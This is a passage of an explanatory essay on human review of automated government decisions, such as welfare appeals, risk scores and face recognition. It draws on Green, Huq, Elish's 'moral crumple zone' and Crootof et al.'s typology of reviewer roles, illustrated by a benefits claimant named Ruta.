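Solove and Matsumi (2024) give probably the best reply to this approach. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. If so, the agency's test may not be a fair comparison, because it found the 200 errors and 500 errors by measuring both sides against the income rule. If a caseworker also noticed that a claimant was confused and probably entitled to a disability benefit she hadn't applied for, the test would not measure that and might count the time as a delay. But Solove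 and Matsumi also think that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

Huq would accept part of this. He thinks software shouldn't decide where there is no sound measure of what it is meant to predict, and mentions tools that score teachers, like the one in Houston. He also excludes decisions with an ethical element. But he bases these limits on what machines could do in 2020, so they would change with the technology. If software could one day weigh competing values well, he would have little reason left to exclude it, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object.

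### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Both of these positions assume that a reviewer either helps or does nothing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human review can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Second, because the policies assume they can, governments keep using faulty or controversial algorithms with a false sense of security.

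One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 criminal case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq reads the ruling as a step towards a right to a human decision, because it rules out full automation. The same feature worries Green. The court could allow the score to stay in use because judges remained free to disregard it, so it had less need to ask whether the score was good enough to use at all. If judges tend to follow such scores, their freedom to disregard them protects few defendants.

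Green also discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from face recognition software. Because officers had to act on the match, people could blame the arrest on bad police work without questioning the software. The officers may well have been careless, but if such carelessness is predictable, a safeguard that depends on officers being careful is a bad one.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such people a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Wagner suspected that some organisations employ reviewers partly to absorb liability, but a moral crumple zone can also form without anyone planning it, because investigators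 look for the last person who handled the case.

In Ruta's case, the error became almost inevitable when the agency chose which payslip fields to extract, at a purchasing meeting perhaps two years earlier. But if a tribunal reversed the refusal, the file would name the clerk. The agency might retrain the clerk and keep the same list of fields, and the next person with late wages would be refused too. Blaming the clerk is therefore unfair and also bad for claimants. Each extra automated reviewer makes the clerk more likely to be blamed, because it adds a supplier who shares the fault while the clerk remains the only person who signs the letter.

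*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) treats this as a problem of mismatched designs. It distinguishes between a person who only monitors the software, one who acts once at the end, and one who interacts with the software throughout. Ruta's clerk acted once at the end. A reviewer who can phone her, look up the payslip and send the file back to an earlier step is much more involved, and could fairly carry more of the responsibility. The paper finds that failures are often beyond the human's control and that British and EU law overlooks some of these differences. It argues that the law should assign responsibility to fit the arrangement instead of "scapegoating" the person.

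Removing the human reviewer would prevent that person from being made a scapegoat, but it could leave nobody accountable for the decision. Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could proceed only if the public reviewed and approved its justification through a democratic process.

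This would require Ruta's agency to test its reviewers before it starts using the software. If its clerks caught 12 of 30 planted errors, the agency could not tell the public that an officer's review would protect claimants. It would have to change the review and test it again, or defend the software without relying on the review. If Green's reasoning is extended to automated reviewers, the agency would also have to show how many of the first system's mistakes the second one catches.

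Under the proposal, the test in which software beat the reviewers counts against the agency's human oversight, but it doesn't by itself justify the software. Two hundred errors may be too many if most affect people with irregular pay, or if the agency could have avoided the problem with a simpler form.

Huq's article contains a good counterexample to this faith in public approval, though he doesn't direct it at Green. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it returned to human decisions and found far fewer of them. A democratic process can therefore reject a good system. Delay can also harm people. If the agency's reviewers make 300 more mistakes than the software on every 10,000 appeals, a year of public review means another year of those extra mistakes. Institutions can also approve things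 as routinely as clerks do, and a committee that reads a 200-page justification on the morning of the vote is not obviously a better safeguard than a clerk who has one minute to click "Confirm".

Still, a committee could at least be given enough time, because it considers one system, while a clerk considers 400 files a day. Green's complaint about individual oversight hasn't changed much. In February 2025 he told the Financial Times that people who oversee automated bans of Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

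### What is the reviewer there to do?

Perhaps reviewers fail so often because nobody has decided what they are for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) take no side on whether people or machines should decide, because they say they couldn't agree. They do agree that lawmakers add people to automated processes carelessly.

"Humans in the Loop" calls the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that people handle unusual cases better than software does, and so requires a human reviewer. But the lists leave out problems that arise when people work with software, such as deferring to it or getting bored.

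Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role a human might have in such a system. The table applies their list to Ruta's agency and shows which roles software could take over.

| Role | What a person might do at the agency | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that the April payment covers two months | Yes, if it doesn't share the first system's mistakes |
| Resilience | Keep urgent claims moving when the system fails | Partly, with a separate backup |
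| Justificatory | Give Ruta reasons for a refusal | It can write reasons, though they may not be what decided the case |
| Dignitary | Treat her as a person who deserves an answer | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No |
| Stand-in | Represent human values in the process | Disputed |
| Friction | Slow down the flow of refusals | Yes, with a built-in delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would remove | No |
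| Interface | Help her understand and use the system | Often |

The agency's test, in which the software made fewer errors, provides evidence mainly about the first row and almost none about the others. If the software corrects mistakes better than the reviewers do, the agency has good reason to stop using people for that task. It might then keep fewer reviewers and give them a different job, such as phoning everyone whose appeal the software would reject. That job would require more skill at listening and explaining, and less at spotting anomalies in payment records.

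Such a reviewer would still need the power to change the outcome, or the role would only make refusals feel better. Some people may prefer no reviewer at all. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often feel stigma, might find it easier to deal with software that doesn't seem to judge them. Ruta might be glad not to discuss her wages with a stranger. That is a reason to offer people a choice, which a dignitary role can accommodate better than a corrective one, because someone who declines an error check, unlike someone who declines a phone call, may lose the rent money.

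The roles can also conflict, as when a reviewer is expected both to slow decisions down and to keep claims moving quickly. A reviewer who is personally accountable for every override has a reason to avoid overriding the system, which weakens their role in correcting its errors. A law that makes someone accountable for a system they can't control creates a moral crumple zone by design, because that person takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

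For this reason Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and software. They say regulators have done this with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, by considering the design of the equipment, the limits of the people who use it, and the organisation around them. For instance, regulators limit how long a train crew may work because they expect people to tire and don't treat it as a personal failing. A cap on files per shift would make the same allowance for Ruta's clerk. Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of how not to regulate such a system.

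A clear job description doesn't guarantee that anyone can do the job, so Green's demand for evidence applies fully here. An agency could write "corrects errors caused by unusual pay" into the clerk's contract, provide a day's training, and still find that the clerk catches only 40% of them. It can at least measure how well the clerk corrects errors. The roles that are hardest to hand to a machine are also among the hardest to check when a person performs them. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a reviewer has protected someone's dignity, and the ratings from the holiday rental experiment show how easily a description of a civil servant can win approval.
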